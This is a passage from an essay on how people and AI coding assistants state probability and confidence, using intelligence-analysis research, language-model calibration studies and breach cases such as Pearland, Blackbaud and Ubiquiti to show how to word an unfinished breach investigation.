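The severity of an event also affects how people read a likelihood word. Psychologists have mostly found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is severe, so "a slight chance" of death sounds more probable than "a slight chance" of a rash. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, list the severity of a hazard's consequences among the known influences and contrast the probability of infection with the probability of death. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in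 Health*, a systematic review of 24 studies of how people put numbers on such terms, reports mild and severe outcomes separately for the same reason.

"Breach" names a more serious event than "download", and a developer is apt to hear it as more probable too, even when the likelihood word is the same. An assistant that describes a log entry as "probably a breach" instead of "probably a download by someone outside the company" can therefore raise a false alarm, however carefully it chose "probably". This is another reason, besides the conflicting legal definitions, to name the specific event, such as a download, instead of calling it a breach.

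The effect may be weaker for some readers. People also interpret a likelihood word according to how common they think the event is, so a developer who believes that breaches happen only to other companies may take "probably a breach" to mean a lower likelihood than the assistant meant. Much of this research concerns illness and other physical hazards, so we can only guess how much the word "breach" changes a developer's estimate. Including a number leaves less room for either adjustment.

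### Printing the number beside the word

Wintle and colleagues tested whether a printed range helps. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and showed each person eight statements from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. Another could click through to the official scale, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence. Everyone then gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

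Only the brackets made a substantial difference. Agreement with the official ranges averaged 66 per cent with the brackets and 32 per cent with the words alone. Readers were least consistent on "unlikely".

Agreement reached only 66 per cent even when the screen showed the official range, partly because of the scoring. The researchers mainly measured the overlap between the reader's range and the official one as a share of the total span the two covered. Someone who answered 60 to 70 per cent for "likely (55–80%)" would score only 40 per cent, although her whole answer lies inside the official range. Understanding probably improved more than the scores suggest.

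An earlier experiment by Budescu and colleagues, which Wintle and colleagues extended, used sentences from United Nations climate reports. Adding numbers in brackets raised agreement from 27 to 40 per cent. Readers who had only a link to the scale opened it about one time in eight. A developer in the middle of other work is unlikely to look more often, so a glossary of likelihood words at the end of a coding assistant's answer would be nearly useless.

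The order of word and number matters too. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" meant "never". When the number came first, their answers were too high about as often as they were too low. With the number alone, most answers were too low. An assistant should therefore put the number first, as in "about a 20 per cent chance (unlikely)", at least for events it considers improbable.

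### The dispute over numbers

Many analysts have still resisted numbers. Kent called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet told him that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent was more troubled by their point that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer encodes it. He admitted this was true and said he deplored it. This is a strong objection to private vocabularies but a weak one to printed percentages, because readers can understand "about 70 per cent" without a glossary.

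The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the US military's intelligence service, tried stating likelihoods as percentages in January 1976. Senior Pentagon officials had complained about phrases such as "hostilities possibly will", and General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that year, thought analysts could use percentages as weather forecasters did. As Marchio recounts, analysts put figures such as 30, 50 or 90 per cent beside judgements in selected reports, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency extended percentages to all major judgements in one of its main series of reports and dropped the letters.

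The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive reason why it ended, but gives most weight to the departure of the officials who had wanted it. In a separate study from April 1977, few of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed seemed bothered by the traditional words. Only about one in six readers answered the trial's survey, and some of them liked the percentages. Don Mathis, a DIA analyst at the time, said that some colleagues lacked training and that nobody consistently tracked how accurate the judgements were, so the trial could not show whether the percentages were right.

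Several analysts in the trial objected that a percentage conveys more precision than a hunch deserves. That objection has lasted longest, and the UK government still gives it as the reason for using words instead of single figures such as 55 per cent. If an assistant reports a 63 per cent chance that a stranger downloaded a file, a developer may reasonably assume that it calculated the figure, even if it was a guess.

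Giving a range answers most of the objection that numbers sound too precise. "Between 55 and 75 per cent" is no more precise than "likely" on the British scale, but the reader doesn't have to guess the limits. If the assistant can't narrow the range enough to be useful, it should say that it can't estimate the chance of a breach.

People's numerical estimates are also often wrong. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on verbal terms and numerical ranges, notes that intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident when researchers compare them with what happened. But a person who writes "very likely" instead of a number makes the same misjudgement, and nobody can score it. Marchio reports that the US National Research Council made this argument to the intelligence agencies in 2011 and urged them to attach numerical probabilities wherever possible so that they could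 evaluate their accuracy over time. How well AI systems' stated certainty matches their accuracy is a separate question, but nobody can measure it well if the systems only ever write "may".

Experiments have repeatedly found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Words take less effort to produce and are harder to prove wrong. A developer deciding whether to wake a colleague at night is receiving the estimate, so they would probably prefer a number.

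The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a recent opinion piece by a former analyst, proposes four categories instead of seven. The writer, who has worked on thousands of assessments, says that very few used the official scale, and that analysts spent time debating whether an event was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. This is believable, and Kent cut eleven steps to five for a similar reason. The complaint that analysts must distinguish steps of five percentage points is less convincing, because only the two bands at the extremes of the American scale are about that narrow, and the other five are between 10 and 25 points wide. The piece also brings back "possible", the word that readers understand least, as its category for 30 to 50 per cent.

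Categories can also be based on how readers interpret the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the numbers that intelligence analysts attach to each phrase. Wintle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 809 members of the public. Such a scale starts closer to what readers already think, but it still has to set one boundary between categories for people who disagree about where it belongs. An assistant that prints its range beside the word needs few categories, since the word only has to agree with the range.

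### How language models use the words

A coding assistant may attach different numbers to these words than its reader does. Petridis and colleagues tested this on 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which both now have successors. They gave each model eleven expressions, one at a time and without a surrounding sentence, and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100. They then compared the averages with the human figures from Mosteller and Youtz.

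The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and their numbers agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", where the models averaged about 51 and people about 37. The models' numbers also differed most from one another for that word. When the researchers asked for a short explanation with each number, several of the stronger models gave more varied answers for "possible" than before, which may reflect the word's two meanings.

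If a model chooses its words by the same numbers, readers will tend to infer a lower probability than the model estimated. When an assistant estimates a 25 per cent chance of theft and calls it "unlikely", a developer may take that to mean 20 per cent. That difference alone would rarely change what the developer does. "Possible" is more dangerous, because the assistant may use it for an even chance while the reader takes it to mean almost no chance. The upward shift was about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive.

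In a round-trip test, researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the starting number by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. A model that answered 50 every time would miss by 25 on average. Four small models did worse than that, and one of them, Mistral-7B, did no better than chance. A developer can learn very little from a likelihood word chosen by such a model, and asking the model to turn the word into a number afterwards won't fix this. The assistant should state the number when it makes the estimate.

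Duan and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that models use these words very differently from people. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer science questions using such phrases, recorded which answers were right, and calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted a correct answer. "Very likely" got 36 per cent, against 85 for people, and "likely" got zero. They did not ask GPT-4o what the phrases mean, so the low value for "very likely" suggests that GPT-4o was often wrong when using it, not necessarily that it misunderstood the phrase.

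Some of the values probably also reflect a shortage of data. For each set of questions, the calculation used 300 questions spread over many phrases. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have the same value, although people read them very differently. A zero for "likely" is hard to take literally, since it would mean the word guaranteed a wrong answer.

In both papers, "possible" suggests a higher probability from a model than from a person. The models' average of 51 per cent is 14 points above the human figure of 37 that Petridis and colleagues use, but only 5 points above the 46 in Duan and colleagues' own collection. The papers differ on "likely" and "very likely". In one, models read these words as slightly higher than people do, and in the other the words receive far lower values. Both results can hold, because one paper measures what models take a word to mean and the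 other measures how often they are right when they use it. For example, a model can interpret "very likely" as about 85 per cent and still use it for answers that are right a third of the time.

Neither paper tests statements about breaches, where a model's own opinion may affect how it interprets words for likelihood. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they believed the statement it described. The effect was much larger in models than in people. If an engineer writes in a ticket that an intruder "possibly" reached the database, an assistant summarising the ticket should quote the word, because turning it into a percentage could replace the engineer's judgement with the assistant's.

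### Rewriting the finding in case B

A typical first report in case B would be "Data may have been accessed." Readers have no agreed number for "may", and the sentence leaves out which data and by whom. It also makes the certain part sound doubtful, because the log shows that somebody received 2 MB of the customer export. Only that person's identity is in question. The assistant could write this instead:

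> An untraced IP address listed the bucket and then received 2 MB of the customer export, enough for about 310 customers' records. I estimate a 60 to 75 per cent chance (likely) that the address belongs to someone with no right to the data. The main alternative is that it belongs to an employee working from home. I can't estimate the chance that someone else downloaded the file during the 61 days without logs.

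The opening sentence reports what the log shows, as Kent's officer reported the runway. The estimate comes next, with its number first, and the range fits "likely" on both official scales. The last sentence expresses what Kent used "possible" for, but in words that nobody will mistake for a low probability. The message doesn't use the word "breach", which could make the estimate seem higher than it is.

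The percentages are an invented judgement, and the assistant should be ready to explain them. The main evidence is that the visitor listed the bucket first. A scanner has to list a bucket to find out what it contains, while an employee who wants a particular file usually opens it through a link she already has. This is decent evidence but far from proof, since employees browse folders too. Another careful assistant might say 50 to 70 per cent. If the assistant's honest range were 40 to 80 per cent, it should give those figures without a likelihood word, because no single term on either scale covers that range.

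The single estimate covers both unauthorised access and theft of the 2 MB, because both depend on who was using the untraced address. If the assistant listed "access: likely" and "theft: likely" separately, the developer might mistake them for two independent signs of an intruder.

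## Confidence, and what "no evidence of a breach" means

The developer in case B learns from the estimate of 60 to 75 per cent how likely it is that a stranger received her customers' records, but not whether the assistant read every log the shop owns or glanced at ten lines. Confidence describes how good and complete the evidence behind a likelihood is.

A coin toss shows the difference between probability and confidence. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) points out that an analyst should be highly confident that the chance of heads is one in two. Nobody knows how the coin will land, but the evidence for that probability is excellent.

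### Confidence levels in American estimates

American intelligence agencies have struggled with this distinction for decades. A National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024) traces the history. In the 1950s analysts used "confidence" roughly as statisticians do, for the margin of error around an estimated number such as Soviet economic output. Kent's article on likelihood words doesn't discuss confidence. In 1984 a committee dealing with a disputed estimate of Soviet chemical weapons produced a "Confidence Level Table", but the table matched likelihood phrases to ranges of probability.

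Between 2000 and 2002 analysts attached confidence levels to more and more of their judgements without giving criteria for them. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq, a formal joint judgement by the intelligence agencies, was one example. It concluded that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Friedman and Zeckhauser count 42 paragraphs supporting that conclusion at the start of the document and two paragraphs of doubt in a text box. They note that the analysts never stated how likely the conclusion was. The United States went to war in 2003 and searched for the weapons but did not find them.

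Defining "high confidence" might have made the writers say how thin the evidence on Iraq was, though it would not have improved that evidence. Congress seems to have reasoned this way in 2004, when it passed a law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence". In 2007 the first version of the directive ICD 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it. They also had to point out gaps and contrary reports and, where appropriate, say what new information would change their confidence.

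But the directive didn't define the confidence levels. Most agencies adopted "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first, and some also considered the analyst's assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the risk that someone was deceiving them. Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow the result. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that likelihood and confidence belong in separate statements, and the 2015 version of the directive adopted it. According to ODNI's paper, agencies were still rewriting their guidance in December 2018, and "moderate" appeared to have become the default for most reports.

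If trained analysts with a directive can't agree on what "moderate confidence" means, a developer is unlikely to guess what a coding assistant means by it. The 2007 rules about reasons are more useful. An assistant can leave out the confidence grade and say which records it read, which are missing, and what would change its conclusion.

### How the two get mixed up

The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme defined three levels of confidence. High confidence meant the information was high-quality, moderate confidence meant it was plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated, and low confidence meant it was too fragmented for solid conclusions. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that the writers had not followed these definitions. The main judgements use the word "confidence" 19 times, each time to convey how probable a statement is. The writers never gave both a likelihood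 and a level of confidence for the same judgement.

US intelligence agencies had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme by mid-2007. Readers couldn't tell whether that put the chance of an active programme nearer 20 per cent or 60 per cent, a question Friedman and Zeckhauser raise.

In a footnote, they add that the writers seemed to use "confidence" for events that had already happened and likelihood words for the future. A coding assistant is especially likely to fall into this habit because nearly everything it reports about a breach is in the past. "I have moderate confidence that nobody stole the data" sounds natural, but it could mean a 60 per cent chance based on good logs or a 90 per cent chance based on hardly any.

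Friedman and Zeckhauser blame the confusion on the belief that an analyst's job is to find the one right answer. To someone who wants certainty, strong evidence and a high probability seem the same. As an example of the information lost, they give a forecast that Iran was "unlikely" to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. The chance could have been 10 or 40 per cent, and the evidence for either figure could have been speculative or reliable. All four combinations fit the word "unlikely", and each might call for a different policy.

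### The objection that probability is enough

ODNI's paper also contains the main argument against reporting confidence separately, which is that the same factors determine both likelihood and confidence. In its example, an analyst can sensibly write that one imaginary country, Sylvania, will "probably" invade another, Freedonia, tomorrow and that she has moderate confidence in this. But if she has low confidence, her evidence is too poor to support "almost certainly", and the paper calls that combination nonsensical.

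A further argument is that a probability is supposed to sum up everything a person knows, including how bad the sources are. An assistant that has seen only one strange log entry should already have moved its estimate towards the rate at which such entries turn out to be thefts. Adding "low confidence" would then count the same weakness twice.

Much of this is right. A developer who has to decide now, with nothing left to check, should treat a 50 per cent chance of theft the same way however the assistant arrived at it. But the Sylvania example doesn't hold everywhere. "This is almost certainly not malware, but I've hardly looked" is reasonable to say about most frozen laptops, because malware rarely causes the freezing.

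A developer can usually look further before she decides. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of analysts who, in 2012, thought Syria's president had about an even chance of losing power. If the analysts had plenty of good information on both sides, one more report would hardly change their estimate. If they had only a little, it might change the estimate dramatically, and officials might prefer to wait for it. Officials can't tell which situation they are in from the probability alone.

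### The same likelihood from good logs and from almost none

Suppose a bookshop and a florist have each left a customer file open to the internet, and an assistant tells each owner there is a 50 per cent chance that a stranger copied it.

The bookshop's complete logs show a single download, made from a shared office where the shop's web contractor rents a desk among many strangers. The contractor can't remember whether he made it, and the office keeps no record of who used its connection. The assistant then finds his timesheet, which shows he was in the office that day. He works there four days in five, so he would probably have been there even if a stranger had made the download. The timesheet lowers the chance that it was a stranger from 50 to 44 per cent.

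The florist never switched logging on. The only clue is a hosting bill that shows an unusual amount of outgoing data on one day, which could have been a backup or a theft. Nobody has opened the backup program's history. If it lists a backup of the right size on that day, the chance of theft drops close to zero, and otherwise the chance rises far above 50 per cent.

The florist should therefore open the backup history before doing anything that can wait ten minutes. The bookshop owner has nothing left to check, so she has to act on her current estimate.

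An estimate can change even when the logs are complete. If the contractor found the file on an old laptop, the bookshop's estimate would change sharply too. Confidence depends on what evidence somebody could still obtain, so the assistant should name that evidence. "About 50 per cent, and the backup history would probably settle it" is more useful to the florist than "50 per cent, low confidence".

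### What an empty search is worth

When an assistant searches for signs of theft and finds none, the developer is likely to hear "no evidence of a breach". *The Absence of Evidence in Breaches*, a blog post from the security company Rapid7, explains that this phrase may mean investigators are working through plenty of records and think access is unlikely. It may also mean that the company keeps no useful records, "so who knows?"

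A search that would probably have found a theft, and didn't, is good evidence that none took place. The strength of that evidence depends on search coverage, the chance that the checks would have found a trace if the event had happened. The post repeats the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but strictly, that is true only of a search that could not have found anything.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose 1,000 shops are in the position of case A and, before anyone reads the logs, the chance that thieves have copied a shop's file is 30 per cent (an invented figure). Thieves would then have copied the file from 300 shops and not from the other 700.

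The logs cover 30 of the 91 days, or 33 per cent. If a thief was equally likely to come on any day, the search finds traces in 99 of the 300 robbed shops and misses the other 201. It also finds nothing in the 700 shops that no thief visited. So 901 developers hear that the search found nothing, and 201 of them, or 22 per cent, have lost their customers' data.

In general, let p be the chance of theft before the search and d the search coverage. A theft that the search misses has probability p(1 − d). No theft has probability 1 − p, and in that case the search also finds nothing. The chance of theft after an empty search is the first of these as a share of both together:

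p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p at 30 per cent and d at 33 per cent, the probability of theft is 22 per cent. If the shop had kept logs for all 91 days, and the search had a 95 per cent chance of finding a theft, it would be 2 per cent. The assistant could truthfully write "I found no evidence of theft" in both cases, although theft is about ten times as likely in the first.

The table gives the chance of theft after an empty search for other starting points.

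| Search coverage | Starting from 5% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| 33% | 3% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 3% | 18% | 43% |
| 80% | 1% | 8% | 23% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 2% | 7% |

The calculation is simpler in betting odds, because an empty search multiplies the odds of theft by 1 − d. A 30 per cent chance is odds of 3 to 7. An empty search that covers a third of the period multiplies those odds by two thirds, which leaves 2 to 7.

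The starting probability is the least reliable part of the calculation. An assistant rarely has good figures on how often strangers find an open bucket, and two careful assistants might start at 10 and 40 per cent. The log coverage is more reliable because it depends largely on dates that anyone can check. If the assistant can't defend a starting figure, it can still tell the developer that the logs cover only a third of the period, and she will know that the search changed the probability little.

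### Where the assumptions fail

The 33 per cent figure depends on theft being equally likely on any day, which may be wrong. If automated scanners find open buckets quickly, thefts will cluster near the start of the exposure, when the shop has no logs. Suppose half of all thefts happen in the first two weeks and the rest are spread evenly over the remaining 77 days. Coverage then falls to about 19 per cent, and the chance that a theft happened even though the search found nothing is 26 per cent instead of 22.

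The opposite error is also possible. A thief who returns every week for new orders leaves many traces, and at least one is probably from the last 30 days. If somebody posted the bucket's address on a forum last week, there would probably be traces from that period too.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant would recognise any theft recorded in the surviving logs. If it would recognise only 95 per cent of such thefts, coverage falls from 33 to 31 per cent, which makes almost no difference here. The recognition rate matters more when a thief uses an employee's login, because the download then looks like ordinary work. It also matters more when the logs are complete, because failing to recognise a theft is then the main way to miss it.

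"No false traces" means that innocent activity never looks like theft. In practice it can, because employees open files from home and from hotels. If one untouched shop in ten had a suspicious entry of this kind, searches would come up empty in fewer untouched shops. The chance of theft after an empty search would then be slightly higher, at 24 per cent, with the other figures in case A unchanged.

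Deleted logs can weaken the evidence from an empty search much more. A visitor who can only read a public bucket can't change its logs, but an intruder with administrator rights often can. Suppose three thieves in ten could erase their traces (another invented figure). The chance that full logs would reveal a theft would fall from 95 to about 67 per cent, and the chance that a theft had occurred despite an empty search would rise from 2 to 13 per cent. The thieves who erase their traces may also be the most capable. An assistant should therefore check whether anyone changed the logging settings during the exposure, and whether a copy of the logs exists where an intruder could not reach it.

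Finally, the answer applies only to the route the assistant searched. In case A, the 22 per cent is the chance that somebody downloaded the export from the bucket. It doesn't include the chance that somebody used the exposed password to copy the same records from the database.

### The Pearland schools

The Pearland Independent School District, near Houston, Texas, noticed unusual activity in its network on 8 November 2022. GovTech's *Pearland Schools Investigating Unusual Network Activity* (2022) reported that the district said there was no evidence the problem had affected any personal information. The specialists the district had hired to find out were still working.

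The superintendent, Larry Berger, then released a video. According to GovTech's *Pearland ISD Warned Families That Hackers May Harass Them* (2022), he repeated that the investigation had found no evidence "so far" that any outsider had accessed sensitive information. He also warned families that the intruders might contact them.

Dissent (2023), the pen name of a writer who covers data breaches, reported in *Perhaps victims shouldn't be so quick to claim "no evidence so far…* that the district sent letters to 55,486 people in June 2023. The records could include names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers.

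The November statements were probably true, but they came from a search that had barely begun. Finding nothing after checking almost nothing leaves the chance of theft where it was. That chance was not small, because the district had confirmed that intruders were inside its system and had reason to think they would contact parents. The intruders could have found parents' details elsewhere, so the warning doesn't prove theft, but intruders who had seen no personal data would be unlikely to contact parents.

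Berger mentioned that the forensic work was unfinished, so a careful listener could have concluded that a breach was still possible. But anyone who remembered only "no evidence" had to wait about seven months for the correction.

The June letters then reused the phrase, this time to say that the district had "no current evidence" that anyone had misused the data. Dissent reasonably asked what people would find out in a few more months. A school district can see very little of what criminals do with stolen records, so any search for misuse covers little unless someone watches the places where such data is sold.

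The press made the opposite mistake. Click2Houston's *More than decade of personal data stolen in Pearland ISD breach* (2023) reported a theft, but Dissent wrote that the intruders had "accessed or acquired" the information, which leaves open whether it was stolen. Pearland ISD used the same two verbs in its letter to describe what the investigators had set out to determine.

Ten years earlier, Dissent (2013) had criticised a related inference in *If you don't know whether data were extracted*. WorldVentures Marketing wrote to customers in 2013 that somebody might have had access to its servers for almost five months and that it had no evidence that card data had been extracted. The firm added, "We believe the risk of harm to you is low." Dissent objected that low risk doesn't follow from the lack of evidence. By the formula, the risk is low after a search finds nothing only if it was low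 to begin with or the search had good coverage. Months of access to card numbers don't suggest a low starting risk, and Dissent's account mentions no search thorough enough to make up for it.

### Blackbaud's denial

Blackbaud, an American company, sells software that charities, schools and hospitals use to keep donor records. In May 2020 it discovered an intruder who had been in its systems since February. *In the Matter of Blackbaud, Inc* (2023) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what listed companies tell investors. Blackbaud settled without admitting or denying the findings.

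By 16 July Blackbaud understood that the intruder had taken at least a million files. Its staff had studied the file names to work out which customers were affected, but neither they nor any outside firm had examined the files' contents. That day the company told more than 13,000 customers that the criminal "did not access" bank account information or social security numbers.

This is a stronger claim than "no evidence", and the search behind it provided almost no support for it. A list of file names can show which product a file came from, but not whether a charity typed a donor's social security number into a field meant for something else. The company should have reported the answer to that question as unknown.

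Within days, Blackbaud received more than a thousand messages from customers, some of whom said they had put such details in unencrypted fields or attachments. By the end of July, staff had confirmed that the intruder had taken some donors' unencrypted bank details and social security numbers. They didn't tell the senior managers responsible for public statements, and the company had no procedure that required them to. Before a coding assistant reports what a file contains, it should read the file or ask the developer what people actually store in it, because a column called "notes" can hold anything.

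The later statements hedged too much. In its quarterly report of 4 August, Blackbaud said the loss of donors' personal data "could" harm the business. On 29 September it disclosed that the criminal "may have accessed" unencrypted fields intended for bank details and social security numbers, although its own staff had confirmed the theft two months before. It was honest to say "may" in mid-July, but misleading by the end of the month. When a search confirms something that was unknown, the wording has to change to say so.

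The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought its own case. Its complaint, *In the Matter of Blackbaud, Inc*, alleges that Blackbaud conducted an "exceedingly inadequate investigation". According to the complaint, the July notice also told customers that they did not need to act because "no personal information about your constituents was accessed". Many customers concluded that they had no reason to warn their donors, so the donors could not protect themselves against identity theft.

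These are allegations, and the two agencies differ on some dates. The SEC places the discovery on 14 May and the FTC on 20 May. They agree that the denial was false and that staff knew it by the end of July. Blackbaud paid a $3 million penalty to the SEC, and the FTC (2024) finalized its own order against the company in May 2024.

### Ubiquiti and the intruder's alarm

The alarming account of the breach at Ubiquiti, which makes routers and security cameras, turned out to need as much checking as the reassuring one. On 11 January 2021 the company told customers that somebody had gained access to some of its systems at an outside cloud provider. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that Ubiquiti urged them to change their passwords and turn on two-factor authentication. The company said it was not aware of evidence that anyone had reached databases of user data, but added that "we cannot be certain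 that user data has not been exposed" (quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Whistleblower*, 2021).

At the end of March the journalist Brian Krebs published the claims of an anonymous source who had helped with Ubiquiti's response. *Whistleblower* (Dissent, 2021) repeats the main ones, that the incident was "catastrophic" and that Ubiquiti had massively downplayed it. According to INCIBE's *Unauthorised access to the Ubiquiti IT infrastructure* (2021), the source also criticised the January statement, saying that the company kept no logs of access to its databases, so its failure to find evidence didn't mean that nobody had got in.

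That reasoning is sound, because coverage is zero when there are no logs and no other source. Ubiquiti answered that outside experts had found no evidence of access to user data. SC Magazine reported another argument, that the attacker had tried to extort money over source code and login details but never claimed to have user data.

The formula also applies to this argument. An extortionist who holds customer records has good reason to mention them, because doing so strengthens the threat. If 80 per cent of such extortionists would mention them (an invented figure), silence has the same effect as a search with 80 per cent coverage that finds nothing, and lowers a 30 per cent chance of a breach to 8 per cent. The silence is evidence, but its strength depends on a guess about how criminals behave.

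*Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, states that Nickolas Sharp secretly stole gigabytes of data from his employer in December 2020 and caused misleading news articles about the company's handling of the theft. The company lost more than $4 billion in market value. Kovacs notes in SecurityWeek that prosecutors never named the company, and identifies it as Ubiquiti. According to TechSpot, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and was the source of the claim that the company lacked the logs.

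Digital Watch's *Ubiquiti employee jailed for staging ransomware attack on own company* reports that he also changed the company's log retention settings to hide what he had done. Anyone who assumed the normal retention period would have overestimated how much time the logs covered.

Sharp's dishonesty doesn't make his point about missing logs wrong. If Ubiquiti had no database logs, finding no sign of access in them proved nothing. But given his guilt, nobody should accept on his word that the logs were missing. The company could have ended much of the argument in January by stating which databases had access logs and for what dates.

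An assistant may see smaller versions of this problem, such as a ransom note in a folder, an anonymous email to the support desk, or a claim in a code comment that someone has copied all the data. Each is evidence that somebody made a claim. The assistant should look for a record that confirms the claim and, until it finds one, report the theft as suspected at most.

### In defence of the phrase

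Despite these cases, "no evidence" is sometimes the best thing an investigator can say. On the first day of an investigation it may be all that anyone knows, and people whose records are at risk want to hear something. Saying "your data may have been stolen" would be based on no more information and could drive customers away, as happened to PageUp.

Investigators can rarely prove that nothing happened, either. In its post, Rapid7 says it would like companies to write that they have evidence that there was no compromise, but concedes that readers are unlikely to see such sentences. A thorough search that finds nothing is usually the closest investigators can get, and at 95 per cent coverage it is strong reassurance. PageUp found no specific evidence of theft after months of forensic work, so its finding deserved more weight than Pearland's similar statement in the first weeks.

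The trouble is that the same phrase fits a search of everything and a search of nothing. A few added words about the search fix that. In case A the assistant could write:

> I found no downloads by unknown addresses in the bucket's logs, which cover the last 30 days. The bucket was public for 61 days before that, and the logs from those days no longer exist, so this search would have missed most earlier thefts. I haven't yet checked the database logs, which may show whether anyone used the exposed password.

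The message contains no percentage because the assistant has no good basis for a starting probability. If the developer asks for a percentage, the assistant can say, "There's a roughly 20 to 25 per cent chance that someone downloaded from the bucket, if you accept that the chance was about 30 per cent before I looked." Including the starting estimate lets her dispute it.

If the logs were complete, the assistant should be much more reassuring. "I searched the logs for all 91 days, nobody changed the logging settings, and no unknown address downloaded the file" gives the developer good reason to think that nobody took the export from the bucket. Hedging that sentence as heavily as the one about 30 days would hide how much stronger the evidence is, and she might spend the night investigating a theft that almost certainly didn't happen.

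## How incident responders and the law word an unfinished investigation

Incident responders, the people who investigate and stop intrusions, nearly always have to report before they know what happened. Much of their professional guidance on communication is about how to do that without saying anything they will regret. Legislators have had to decide how sure a firm must be before it has to act, because a duty to report a breach would be of little use if it began only when the investigation ended.

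### Events and incidents

The current version of the standard American guidance, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an "event" as anything observable that involves computers, even an ordinary login. An "incident" is an occurrence that endangers a system or its information without lawful authority, or that violates the law or a security policy. An imminent danger or violation also counts.

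Responders can declare an incident without first proving a theft. They compare what they see with criteria they wrote in advance. They may use both known and assumed characteristics of the activity, and they should consider known false positives.

In case A, the open bucket is almost certainly a security incident, because a public file of customer records would violate any reasonable security policy, whether or not anyone opened it. The assistant can therefore call it a security incident on the first day. But the developer learns very little from that term, since it would also apply to a virus on a laptop with no data on it.

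Nelson and colleagues also sort messages sent during an incident by audience. Coordination goes to the people handling the incident, formal notification goes to customers, regulators and others affected, and public communication goes to everyone else. Responders may also share technical details with other organisations. An assistant's message to a developer is coordination, so it can include the network address, file name and exact log entry, which a press statement would leave out. For the same reason, the assistant's message shouldn't go into a public issue tracker. Incident records can describe weaknesses that are still open, and NIST wants only authorised people to see them.

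### Saying what is known and what is not

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote its manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* for epidemics and disasters, but the advice also suits data breaches. It advises officials to say what they know, what they don't know and what they are doing to find out, and to tell people when to expect more information.

In case B, the assistant knows that 2 MB left the bucket but not who received it. It can find out more by comparing the address with employees' home connections. The promise of an update is harder to keep, because many assistants work only while the developer has a session open. Instead, the assistant can name the check that would change its answer and say whether that check has started.

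Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns organisations against both exaggerating and downplaying an incident. Its *Guidance on effective communications in a cyber incident* notes that some reassurances can cause trouble later, such as a statement that there is no known impact on staff or personal data. The Pearland school district made a similar statement.

The NCSC also tells organisations not to say anything they may have to retract. This need not rule out estimates that could change, which are almost all an assistant can offer about case B. If the assistant says "probably a stranger, judging by the bucket logs alone" and the address turns out to be an employee's, the statement was still a fair account of the evidence in those logs. The assistant can give a new estimate without retracting the old one.

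The NCSC New Zealand's *Public communications for cyber security incidents* tells firms to write down what they don't yet know, and not to say "No data has been breached" before the investigation is complete. It also advises against "only" and "just", and would replace "The incident only affected 100 people" with "The incident was limited to 100 people." The second version sounds less dismissive, but it still claims that nobody else was affected. "We have identified 100 affected people so far" would avoid both problems.

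One of NCSC New Zealand's model statements is worse, because it understates what the firm knows. In the scenario, an attacker has copied data out of a firm's systems, locked the systems and demanded a ransom. The suggested message says that "some data may have been stolen", although the scenario gives the theft as a fact. Blackbaud's September 2020 disclosure understated what the company knew in much the same way. NCSC New Zealand wants firms to hold back details that could help the attacker. That is a good reason to hide how the clean-up is going, but not to hide the theft, which the attacker already knows about.

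The agencies differ slightly on updates. The British agency recommends regular progress reports, while New Zealand's accepts silence when a firm has nothing new, provided the firm's first message said to expect this. The second approach is probably better for a developer at work. Repeating "still no evidence of theft" every ten minutes adds nothing, and she may take the repetition as growing evidence that nothing was stolen.

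### Why early figures are provisional

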